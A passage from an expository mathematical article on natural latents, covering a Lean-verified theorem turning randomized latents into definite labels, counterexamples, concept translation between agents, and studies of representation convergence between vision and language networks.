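for every latent Λ. The left side is the label's total deterministic error, and the bracket on the right is the latent's total stochastic error. The constant depends neither on the distribution nor on how many values the observations can take. Lorell's first proof gave c = 1771, and later work brought it down to 96.

The same label Γ works for every latent Λ. A finite table of pairs can be sorted into groups in only finitely many ways, so one of those ways has the lowest total error, and it can serve as Γ.

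The bounty required a slightly weaker result than the theorem. If each of a latent's three errors is at most ε, then there should be a label whose three errors are each at most a fixed multiple of ε. This follows because the latent's total error is at most 3ε, and the theorem gives a label whose total error is at most 96 times that, or 288ε. No single error can exceed the total. The bound in the failed proof of 2025 was 9ε.

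### A label that may need both observations

Γ is a function of the pair (X,Y), so computing it exactly may take both feeds. But if the deterministic redundancy errors are small, Alice and Bob can each tell its value nearly all the time from their own feed, which makes it a reasonable candidate for a concept that each observer has alone.

A function of the pair has no private randomness, so its stochastic and deterministic errors are equal. The theorem therefore means that private randomness can lower the total error by at most a factor of c. Alfred and Jeremy had already considered labels that are functions of the pair, and noted that Alice's error for such a label is at most H(Y|X), since she lacks only Bob's observation.

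A label that Alice could compute exactly would be more convenient, but no universal constant exists for such labels. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob have two independent pairs of the rare alarms that broke the 2025 argument. In system 1, as before, Bob's alarm rings with a tiny probability s, and Alice's rings half the times Bob's does and never otherwise. System 2 reverses the roles. Let Γ record Alice's alarm in system 1 and Bob's alarm in system 2. Given Γ, Alice's and Bob's observations are independent. Bob has s bits of uncertainty about Alice's alarm in system 1, and Alice has s bits about Bob's alarm in system 2, so the total error is 2s.

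Alice cannot compute Bob's part of this label. She could report her own alarm from system 2 instead, but Bob's alarm there misses half of her rings, so when his is silent there is still a small chance that hers rang. This leaves him with about (s/2)(log₂(1/s) + 2.44) bits of uncertainty. If she leaves system 2 out of her label, she avoids this uncertainty, but the dependence that the label then fails to explain is only s bits smaller than the uncertainty was. For alarms that ring one time in a million, the best label Alice can compute has a total error of about 11.2s, or 5.6 times that of Γ. The ratio grows without limit as s approaches zero, and passes 96 when s is around 10⁻¹¹⁵. By symmetry, the same is true of the best label Bob can compute.

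### Making and checking the proof

Lorell spent about a month testing ways to use language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Another researcher had tried the same thing with Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic. After about two weeks, the model reported a similar result with a large constant. The researcher did not trust it and asked for a version in Lean, but gave up after another week, during which the model kept finding and fixing flaws.

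Even when the kernel accepts a proof, someone has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

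Some statements are very hard to check in this way. According to Xena, a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Lorell's theorem needs only entropies of finite distributions, and people who read its statement and definitions found that they matched the conjecture.

One researcher had also written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. A little connecting code now derives that statement from Lorell's proof. The researcher ran the result through comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

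The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Such proofs could contain code that changes how Lean interprets a statement or tampers with the computer checking the proof. Comparator therefore starts from a trusted file that contains only the statement. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. An optional setting adds a second kernel, nanoda, so that a bug in one kernel alone would not let a false proof through.

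With a handwritten statement and comparator, nobody has to rely on a language model's description of what it proved.

### From 1771 to 96

Lorell did not try to explain where the constant 1771 came from and expected to replace it soon. A contributor working with Claude Fable reduced it to 698. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, then rebuilt that proof from a clean copy. All 8,734 build jobs succeeded, and the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude Opus 5 also found that 698 appeared only in a separate theorem, while the main theorem, which other projects would import, still had 1771. A later revision reduced the constant to 96.

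The constant cannot be much below 2. Alfred and Jeremy's calculations showed that the noisy bit requires at least 1.818. Lorell's own tests repeatedly gave 1.838, which suggested that this might be the true value. Another contributor then proved in Lean that the constant is at least 1.948, so the numerical searches had missed some harder distributions. It may be slightly higher still, because for two very accurate thermometers, rounding the readings has about twice the total error of the best randomized latent. If no definite label does better than rounding, the constant must be at least about 2.

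The constant determines how small a randomized latent's error must be for the theorem to guarantee a useful label. The table gives the total stochastic error, in bits, that is low enough for each of two guarantees. If the deterministic redundancy errors add up to at most 0.02 bits, Hellman and Raviv's guessing bound implies that labels match at least 99% of the time.

| Constant | For a total deterministic error of at most 0.1 bits | For labels that match at least 99% of the time |
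|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |
| 698 | 0.00014 | 0.00003 |
| 96 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| 1.948 (no proof can go lower) | 0.051 | 0.010 |

With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 bits only if the latent's total stochastic error is at most about a thousandth of a bit. The errors for the noisy bit and the thermometers are far larger. At 11% noise, the best randomized latent for the noisy bit has a total error of 0.275 bits, so the theorem guarantees a label with an error of at most 26 bits, whereas a constant label has an error of only half a bit. For accurate thermometers, the guaranteed bound is about 60 bits. This improves on a constant label only if the readings share more than 60 bits, which would require thermometers with errors of about two billionths of a billionth of a degree.

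The theorem is more useful when the simple baselines have large errors and the latent has a very small one. In the room with the cat or the dog, a constant and a copy of Alice's feed each have a total error of 1 bit. Suppose a researcher studying a similar pair of feeds finds a randomized latent with a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits. The theorem then guarantees that some definite label has a total error below 0.1 bits, less than a tenth of either baseline's, even if the latent contains a lot of private noise.

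### Holding the mediation error fixed

The theorem bounds only the sum of the errors, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ, the latent it replaces. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to a stronger result that one contributor wanted, in which Γ leaves no more dependence unexplained than Λ does and Γ's deterministic redundancy errors stay within a fixed factor of Λ's stochastic ones.

It uses the noisy bit with flip probability q. To produce the latent, toss a biased coin that neither observer sees. With probability λ it lands heads, and the latent is then a copy of Alice's bit. Otherwise the latent is blank. Its errors are weighted averages of the errors of a copy and of a constant:

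mediation error = (1 − λ)(1 − h(q))

stochastic redundancy errors = 0 for Alice and λh(q) for Bob.

A constant label leaves 1 − h(q) bits unexplained, slightly more than the latent does, so the strict condition excludes the constant for every positive λ.

Every other label has deterministic redundancy errors of at least h(q) in total. The four possible pairs form the corners of a square, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), so that neighbouring corners share one observer's value. If Γ takes different values at (0,0) and (0,1), Alice cannot determine Γ when she sees a 0. She sees a 0 half the time, and the two pairs then have probabilities 1 − q and q, so this adds ½h(q) to the total. A change along any of the other three sides also adds ½h(q). If Γ changes on one side, it has to change back on another, because going around the square returns to the starting corner. It therefore changes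 on at least two sides, and the total is at least h(q). A copy of X changes on exactly two sides, so its total is exactly h(q).

For 10% noise, the figures in bits are as follows.

| Chance that the latent reveals Alice's bit, λ | Largest mediation error allowed | Latent's stochastic redundancy errors, total | Cheapest allowed label's deterministic redundancy errors, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
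| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.235 | 0.469 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.469 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.469 | 100 |

The ratio is 1/λ at every noise level, so no fixed factor is large enough.

The counterexample depends on mixing latents in arbitrary proportions, which definite labels don't allow. Each latent can be plotted as a point, with its mediation error on one axis and the sum of its redundancy errors on the other. For randomized latents the achievable points form a convex set, because a recorded coin toss can mix any two latents, and varying the coin's bias gives every point on the line between them. A definite label is a partition of the pairs into groups, and four pairs have only 15 partitions, so definite labels give at most 15 isolated points. If the mediation error may not rise at all, matching a latent that has moved only slightly along the line can require a jump from the constant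 label to a full copy.

Adding up the errors removes this advantage. The coin latent's total error is a weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so at least one of those two labels has a total that is no higher. Only mixtures that don't record the toss can lower the total, and Lorell's theorem limits that gain to a factor of 96.

Several weaker versions of the fixed-mediation statement avoid this counterexample. One allows Γ a fixed extra amount η of unexplained dependence. A constant Γ is then allowed when λ is at most η/I(X;Y), which keeps the ratio for these latents below I(X;Y)/η. With 10% noise and η = 0.01 bits, that limit is 53.

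Digital thermometers refute the version that lets the mediation error grow by a fixed factor. If the error may double, the constant is available whenever λ is ½ or less, and the ratio never exceeds 2. But suppose the latent is the exact temperature of the room, which has a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors that add up to about 1 bit at most. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the two readings must be exactly independent given Γ. For correlated Gaussian readings, this is possible only if each value of Γ fixes either Alice's reading or Bob's to its last decimal place. Every further digit on the displays then adds about 3.3 bits to Γ's redundancy errors, while the latent's errors hardly change.

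Another option is to keep a sum but weight the mediation error by w. For any fixed w above 1, the existing theorem gives a bound with a factor of 96w, because changing the weight from 1 to w multiplies any total by between 1 and w. For w below 1, the factor is 96/w. Smaller factors may well be possible, but no single factor can cover all weights. When w is very large, Γ must explain almost everything, and the thermometers then make the ratio arbitrarily large.

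### More observers and continuous readings

A contributor who relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extended the theorem to any number of observations, again in Lean. In this version, the constant depends on that number, and the mediation error is the dependence that remains among all the observations together once the latent is known.

With three or more observers, a concept can be widely available in more than one sense. According to a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a latent is strongly redundant if each observation alone nearly determines it. It is weakly redundant if the observations still nearly determine it after any one of them is removed. With two observers, the conditions are the same.

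Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Alice sees the first coin, Bob sees the second, and Carol learns only whether the two match. Any two of them can work out both results, so the pair of results is a perfect weakly redundant concept. None of them can work out both results alone. Because any two of their observations are independent, the only label all three can compute separately is a constant, which leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained.

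The contributor meant to prove the strong version but noticed, after announcing the result, that the proof covered only the weak one. An updated proof covers the strong version and every intermediate requirement on how many observations may be missing.

The theorem for two observers requires finitely many values, but rounding extends it to most continuous measurements. Suppose the two exact readings share a finite amount of information, and so do the latent and the pair of readings. If Alice and Bob keep enough decimal places, their rounded readings share nearly as much information as the exact ones, and the latent's stochastic errors barely change. The theorem then provides a label for the rounded readings. Each observer can determine this label at least as well from the exact reading as from the rounded one. By the chain rule, the label's mediation error rises by at most the shared information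 lost in rounding. Keeping more decimal places makes that loss as small as we like, so any factor above 96 works for exact readings, provided the latent's total stochastic error is not zero.

### An existence proof

Lorell published the proof only as Lean code, and joked that a prose version would not be fit for "even impolite human company". One reader asked why a problem so simple to state had no simple proof. Perhaps an intermediate theory that would make the proof short is missing, or perhaps the conjecture is not quite the natural one. Lorell did not know, and had not studied the details of the proof closely. A proof with a constant near the true value would probably explain more, since an argument that loses a factor of 50 may not address whatever makes the hard cases hard.

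The theorem also gives no practical way to find Γ. We can try every partition only when the table is very small. There are 15 partitions when each observation has two values, 21,147 with three, about 10 billion with four, and nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ with five.

One heuristic for larger tables starts from a good randomized latent Λ and looks for a label with the same information content. The label's entropy should equal I(Λ;X,Y), and it should carry as much information about X, and about Y, as Λ does. If a label meets these targets exactly, then

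H(Γ|X) = H(Γ) − I(Γ;X) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(Λ;X) = I(Λ;Y|X).

Alice's deterministic error for Γ then equals her stochastic error for Λ, and the same calculation works for Bob. By the sum rule, the mediation errors are also equal, so the label would do as well as the randomized latent. This method cannot work in general, because every definite label has at least 1.8 times the total error of the best latent for the noisy bit at 11% noise. One can still search for the label that comes closest to the targets, but no theorem yet limits how far it may fall short.

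## Translating concepts between two agents

So far, Alice and Bob have each seen one observation and looked for a label they could both work out from what they saw. Wentworth and Lorell instead consider Alice and Bob as two agents who each model the whole pair (X,Y) and explain it with their own latent. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who had only Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

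The agents must divide the data into X and Y in the same way and assign the same joint distribution to the pair. Each agent's latent must also explain all the dependence between X and Y in that agent's own model. The agents may disagree about everything else, including any data outside the pair.

Wentworth and Lorell's bounds get worse as the number of observations grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations.

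### The translation inequality

Let Γ be Alice's latent and Λ be Bob's. Then

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains once we know Bob's latent. The right side is the mediation error of Bob's latent plus the two deterministic redundancy errors of Alice's latent.

To prove it, we split the uncertainty into the part that X would resolve and the part that it would not:

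H(Γ|Λ) = I(Γ;X|Λ) + H(Γ|X,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Γ|X), because learning Λ as well as X cannot increase the average uncertainty. For the other term, we let Y join Γ, which can only increase the information about X, and then apply the chain rule:

I(Γ;X|Λ) ≤ I(Γ,Y;X|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Γ;X|Y,Λ).

The final term here is at most H(Γ|Y), and adding the pieces gives the inequality.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X and Y. If the pipe is the only connection between them, anything that appears at both ends must have passed through it.

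Suppose Bob's latent has a mediation error of 0.01 bits and Alice's concept has deterministic redundancy errors of 0.02 bits each. Given Bob's latent, the uncertainty about Alice's concept is then at most 0.05 bits, so by Hellman and Raviv's bound, someone with Bob's latent can name Alice's value at least 97.5% of the time. If her concept has a thousand equally likely values, it contains about 10 bits, and Bob's latent provides all but at most 0.05 bits.

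Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Alice's concept is the winner of the first batch, heads or tails, and Bob's latent is the exact bias. Their theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives an upper limit of 0.12 bits on the uncertainty that remains about Alice's concept once the bias is known. They leave halving this limit as an exercise. The first batch determines its own winner, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, by a normal approximation.

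The inequality doesn't include Alice's mediation error or Bob's redundancy errors, so Bob's latent can contain any amount of extra detail or noise, and the translation may work in only one direction. For example, if either half of the data reveals a person's concept, and a neural network's latent explains how the halves are related, then the network's latent nearly determines the person's concept.

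But the inequality does not limit how hard the translation is to compute. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X. This perfect mediator determines every label that Alice can compute from X, but reading a label from it could require breaking the cipher. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

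### What a random latent can guarantee

If Alice's latent is random, it is unclear what H(Γ|Λ) refers to, because each agent's model specifies how that agent's own latent depends on the data but not how the two latents depend on each other. This problem doesn't arise for definite labels computed from the data, because the data fix both values. For random latents, Wentworth and Lorell's earlier version needed the further assumption that the latents are independent given X and Y. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a forum post from May 2025, describes this as all interaction between the latents passing through the environment.

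With that assumption, the proof above works with stochastic errors in place of deterministic ones. If A is Alice's latent and B is Bob's,

I(A;X,Y|B) ≤ I(X;Y|B) + I(A;Y|X) + I(A;X|Y).

The left side now measures how much information about the data Alice's latent would add to Bob's. When it is small, Bob's latent contains nearly all the information about X and Y that Alice's does, but it doesn't necessarily determine the value of Alice's latent.

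In the simplest example, Alice's and Bob's latents each combine the animal in the room with a separate coin flip. The left side is zero, but Bob's latent leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

Each agent could drop the coin here, but the randomness is harder to remove with a noisy bit. Suppose the noise is 11% and both agents use the 95% latent, which had the lowest total stochastic error. Alice and Bob follow the same recipe on the same data, but they draw separately, so their latents differ 14% of the time. Knowing Bob's value leaves 0.58 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Of this, 0.36 bits is private randomness that would remain even if we knew all the data, and the other 0.22 bits is information about the data. The inequality limits only the second part, to 0.275 bits.

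Under the machine-checked theorem, Alice can replace a good random latent with a definite label before translating. If her latent has a total stochastic error of T, any latent of Bob's with no mediation error determines the new label to within 96T bits. If T is 0.0001 bits, that is about 0.01 bits.

### Why the conditions are necessary

Alice does not know which latent Bob will use. It could be a copy of X or a copy of Y, since both are perfect mediators. If Alice's concept Γ must be recoverable from every perfect mediator to within δ bits, then H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) must both be at most δ.

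Those are her deterministic redundancy errors. Since the set-up requires her latent to mediate, it must be a deterministic natural latent. Without the mediation requirement, a constant would satisfy the guarantee, because a concept with only one value can always be translated.

This argument assumes that Bob can use raw data as a latent, which a system with limited memory might be unable to do. If we know more about Bob, weaker conditions may be enough for translation. Suppose both agents explain two thermometer readings by the actual temperature of the room. They can translate the temperature perfectly, even though neither reading determines it and each redundancy error is infinite when the temperature has unlimited decimal places. But this doesn't guarantee that Alice can translate if Bob models the readings in some other way.

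Wentworth and Lorell want this protection partly so that concepts can survive scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet. A physicist cannot inspect the variables of a future theory. But if the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory's variables explain how those parts are related, then a natural latent over the two parts will carry over to the new theory.

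### Near-uniqueness

Suppose now that Γ and Γ′ are both deterministic natural latents for the same data. Each is available from either observation and each mediates, so we can apply the inequality in both directions. Adding the results gives

H(Γ|Γ′) + H(Γ′|Γ) ≤ total error of Γ + total error of Γ′.

If two labels each have a total error of 0.05 bits, knowing one leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the other, so they are nearly the same label with its values renamed. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* argues that such a label is therefore a natural meaning for a word, because two speakers can settle on it without agreeing on it beforehand.

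When the errors are larger, the two concepts can differ more. For the thermometers with errors of 0.1 °C, rounding Alice's reading to the nearest half degree has a total error of about 1.25 bits. Shifting the grid by a quarter of a degree barely changes the error, so the data don't favour either grid, but each interval now overlaps two intervals of the original grid equally. Each label therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other, a total of 2 bits, which is within the 2.5 bits the inequality allows.

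The inequality also applies to labels that do not mediate. Since a natural latent Γ mediates, any label that each observation nearly determines on its own is nearly a function of Γ. So a natural latent is approximately the largest label that the observations share, as well as the smallest mediator.

### Agents whose predictions differ

Agents that learn from different data will not have exactly the same joint distribution, so the theorem must allow for some differences in their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a forum post from June 2024, shows that one natural way of allowing for these differences is impossible.

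In its example, X is a string of a million random bits sent into a channel and Y is the string that comes out. Y equals X if the channel works and is an independent random string if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is equally certain that it is broken. Alice's distribution is P and Bob's is Q.

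The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. Under P, the strings almost always match. Bob gave any particular matching pair a probability 2⁵⁰ times lower than Alice did, which adds 50 bits to his loss. When the strings differ, the same calculation applies with the roles reversed.

Under P, a copy of X is a natural latent with an average error of about a billionth of a bit. It mediates exactly, and the error arises only because Y fails to determine it when the channel is broken, which leaves a million bits undetermined with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Under Q, a constant has the same tiny error, because the strings are almost always independent. The two natural latents therefore differ by a million bits, although the divergence between P and Q is only 50 bits. A longer channel increases the difference but leaves the divergence at 50 bits.

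The example can be altered so that P and Q are close by any ordinary standard, which answers the objection that a single look at the two strings would almost certainly show which agent is right. Suppose both agents know that the channel is idle 99.98% of the time, with nothing at either end. The probabilities they assign to any event now differ by at most 0.02 percentage points, and the divergence is 0.01 bits. The latents still differ by a million bits when the channel is active, or 200 bits on average once idle time is included. With a channel of five billion bits, the average difference is a million bits again, and both latents still have errors of around a billionth of a bit.

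*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* connects the example to the fragility of K. K is a million bits if the channel is certain to work, but zero under P.

### What survives the counterexample

The translation inequality still holds if we calculate every error under a single distribution. Bob's constant has almost no mediation error under Q but a million bits of it under P, so the inequality gives no useful bound. One remedy in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is therefore to assume a true distribution of the data and require both agents' latents to be natural under it. Alice and Bob may then have slightly different beliefs, but each must be right about the errors of their own latent.

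Small differences between the agents' distributions are also harmless when the observations are small. Suppose the agents' probabilities for any event differ by at most δ, and each observation contains N bits. By a standard continuity bound for entropy, evaluating a latent under the other agent's distribution changes each of its errors by at most about 2(Nδ + h(δ)) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. With δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.007 bits for 20-bit observations and about 200 bits for million-bit observations.

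The post also describes a latent that changes less between the two agents. Each agent redraws X from its own probabilities given Y, redraws Y from its own probabilities given X, and uses the two new strings as the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* introduced this construction to get close to the best achievable errors without searching for the best latent. By the chain rule, the agents' probabilities for each redrawn string diverge by at most D(P‖Q) on average, so their probabilities for the pair diverge by at most twice that. In the example, this bound is 100 bits for a latent of two million bits. With n observations, the factor is n instead of two, and the post describes the resulting bound as mediocre.

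This stability comes from randomness. Under Q, the redrawn strings are almost always pure noise, so the latent has about two million bits of entropy that nobody could recover from the data. Neither agent can tell which value the latent has, even though they nearly agree about what its values mean.

A commenter on the post asked whether realistic agents would form a single latent for a mixture like P. People with two incompatible theories usually keep a separate set of concepts for each, along with a probability that each theory is right.

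For this example, we can make that suggestion concrete with a label that equals the string if X and Y match and "broken" otherwise. The table compares the label's total deterministic error, in bits, with those of the two original latents. The last column is for an agent who considers both possibilities equally likely.

| Label | Alice's distribution P | Bob's distribution Q | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
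| Copy of X | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000,000 | 500,001 |
| Constant | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 499,999 |
| The string if X and Y match, otherwise "broken" | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 |

The new label is about 10,000 times better than the original latents under the distributions those latents were designed for. If Bob gradually becomes convinced that the channel works, the label's error rises to 2 bits when he thinks it equally likely to work or not, then falls again. The error reaches 2 bits because neither string alone shows whether the channel worked. Alice still expects a million bits of information from the label and Bob expects almost none, but they can use the same label and mean the same thing by it.

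So a natural latent can have low error under one agent's beliefs and still be the wrong concept to share with an agent who has other beliefs. The post considers also requiring latents to remain valid when an agent updates, but leaves open whether suitable latents exist beyond this example. Another commenter doubted that such stability is always desirable. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists abandon one theory of brain activity for another, and their concepts should then change too.

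### Is there a largest nearly shared variable?

Everything so far assumes that a mediator is available. Two observers often share something definite but also have a lot of other dependence between them that no good concept explains. When exact agreement is required, the component label J from the graph of possible pairs contains everything they share, whether or not J mediates. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell asked for an approximate version of J.

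Call a latent nearly shared if both its stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. The bounty asked for a proof that, for any X and Y, there is a variable Ω with three properties, each to within a small fixed multiple of ε:

- Ω is itself nearly shared.
- Once we know Ω, no nearly shared latent provides further information about X and Y.
- X and Y together determine Ω.

Combining all the shared latents into one long list works if each is shared exactly, but if they are only nearly shared, their errors can add up and the list as a whole may be far from shared.

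A positive answer would have implied the conjecture that Lorell proved in 2026. Lorell's theorem does not imply a positive answer, because the bound in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* is on a total error that includes the mediation error. Suppose Alice and Bob both see the result of one coin flip, and also have a thousand independent bits with 11% noise. The best randomized latent has a total error of about 275 bits, nearly all from the noisy bits. A constant has a total error of about 501 bits, which is well within the theorem's factor. A constant would therefore satisfy the theorem even though it omits the coin flip, which Ω would have to include.

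A commenter on the bounty post proposed a counterexample made only of noisy bits. Alice has n fair bits, and Bob has a noisy copy of each. Bob's uncertainty about each of Alice's bits is h(q), so any one of them is nearly shared if we set ε to h(q). Ω has to account for all of these bits, so its redundancy errors should grow with n. The commenter noted that the argument was missing a step, since Ω might keep most of what Alice and Bob share about each bit while dropping nearly all of what they don't.

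The hypercontractive inequality used earlier for Gaussian readings rules this out. For one noisy bit, it is equivalent to

I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ≥ 2q I(Λ;X,Y).

Each bit of information a latent carries about the pair therefore adds at least 2q bits to its redundancy errors, and these amounts sum over independent pairs.

With 130 bits and 0.1% noise, ε is 0.0114. If we allow Ω ten times that error, its two redundancy errors can total at most 0.228 bits. Ω may leave at most 0.114 bits of uncertainty about each of Alice's bits, so it carries at least 0.886 bits of information about each one. This adds at least 0.00177 bits per pair to the redundancy errors, or 0.230 bits in all, which is more than the 0.228 allowed. We can rule out any larger fixed factor in the same way by reducing the noise and adding more bits, so the answer to the bounty question as stated is no.

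Alice and Bob agree on any one of these bits 99.9% of the time, but they agree on all 130 only 88% of the time, so the whole collection is a much worse shared concept than each bit, which is a good one by itself.

A later counterexample, offered in response to the bounty, uses only one noisy event. Alice has a string of n random bits, and Bob sees the whole string except with probability ε, when he sees a blank. Bob's uncertainty about any single bit is then ε. If Ω is a copy of Alice's string, his uncertainty about Ω is nε. If Ω is a copy of what Bob sees, Alice has h(ε) bits of uncertainty about whether it is blank. When ε is one in a million, h(ε) is about 21 times ε, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. Other choices of Ω cannot keep the factor bounded either, once n is large and ε is small. Because Alice cannot tell when Bob sees a blank, an Ω that nearly always reveals each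 bit must still reveal most of the string in those cases, when Bob has none of it.

Both counterexamples rely on comparing a large variable with a small one by the same absolute standard. The commenter who proposed the noisy bits also suggested a relative standard, judging a variable by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. Under that standard, Alice's full set of noisy bits is exactly as well shared as any one of them, and the same holds for her string in the second example. It is still unknown whether a largest shared variable always exists under this standard. The commenter suspected that even a corrected conjecture would hold only for distributions whose variables have a roughly sparse, hierarchical structure.

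## Networks trained on different views: images and captions

Lorell's theorem guarantees a good definite label wherever a good enough randomized latent exists, but it does not show that two networks will learn such a label in training. Images and their captions are a natural way to test this, with a vision network trained only on pictures as Alice and a language model trained only on text as Bob.

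*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, such as images and captions, and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and both come from one world, Z. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks, trained on more data and more tasks, to recover more of Z from either.

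### Counting shared neighbours

The activations of two networks have different lengths and axes, so we cannot compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images closest to it in the vision network, and for its caption, the ten other captions closest to it in the language model. The score is the fraction of entries the two lists share, counting an image and its own caption as the same entry, averaged over all the pairs. Identical representations score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Nobody knew in advance which layers to compare, so they tried every combination and kept the highest score.

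The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision networks were trained to classify images, some to fill in missing patches, some (DINOv2) to recognize different crops of the same photograph, and some (CLIP) to match images with captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks. The highest score was 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

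Two networks could produce that score with little agreement. Suppose they agree on which of 16 equal groups, such as maps or portraits, each pair belongs to, but order the pairs within a group independently. Each list then contains 10 of the same 63 candidates, so the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16, with only four shared bits. Other patterns could also produce it, such as perfect agreement on 15% of the pairs and chance-level agreement on the rest.

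### Correcting for size and chance

Larger networks can score higher without having more in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. Deeper networks have more layers to search for the best match. Wider networks have more dimensions, which inflates measures such as CKA that compare the whole pattern of similarities, even for random vectors. To correct for both, they repeated the entire search hundreds of times, shuffling the captions each time. Their calibrated score is zero unless the real pairing scores higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

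They applied this to 204 combinations of a vision network and a language model. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already removes some of the bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero. The neighbour score's correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, but a measure sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours showed no alignment beyond chance for most combinations. This suggests that more capable language models share more neighbours with the vision networks, without the distances between those neighbours matching more closely.

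*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also compares larger-scale structure, again on 204 combinations, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger networks share more of these links, but the trend weakens when the links must also have nearly the same length.

The score also depends on the number of images. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision networks or two language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. The image–text score stayed stable only when the lists of nearest neighbours grew with the pool, to 1% of its size.

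A score of 0.008 is far above chance, which for 15 million pictures is below one in a million. If the networks agreed only on how to sort the pictures into 16 groups, they would score just 0.00001, so they must also share finer distinctions. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the remaining matches are near-duplicates that their filter missed. They also argue that scoring above chance is not the relevant test, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

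They found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. Across the language models they tested, the correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions from the DOCCI dataset. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length.

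| Source | Captions | Pool | Image–text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, best pair | Wikipedia | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Wikipedia | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Web images | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Herbst and colleagues | Wikipedia | 1,024 | 0.143 |
| Herbst and colleagues, best pairs | DOCCI | 1,024 | Above 0.3 |

The higher scores also come from a small pool, so they measure coarse structure. In the equal-groups calculation, a score of 0.3 requires about 30 groups, or just under five bits. Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained networks can outscore CLIP, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. Neighbour overlap therefore does not directly measure how well one view identifies the other.

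### The argument from contrastive training

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. They consider a world of discrete events and a network trained by contrastive learning to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. The network turns each observation into a vector, and its judgement can depend only on the inner product of the two vectors.

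The best inner product for this task is the logarithm of the odds that the two observations occurred together. Up to an added constant, this is their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))],

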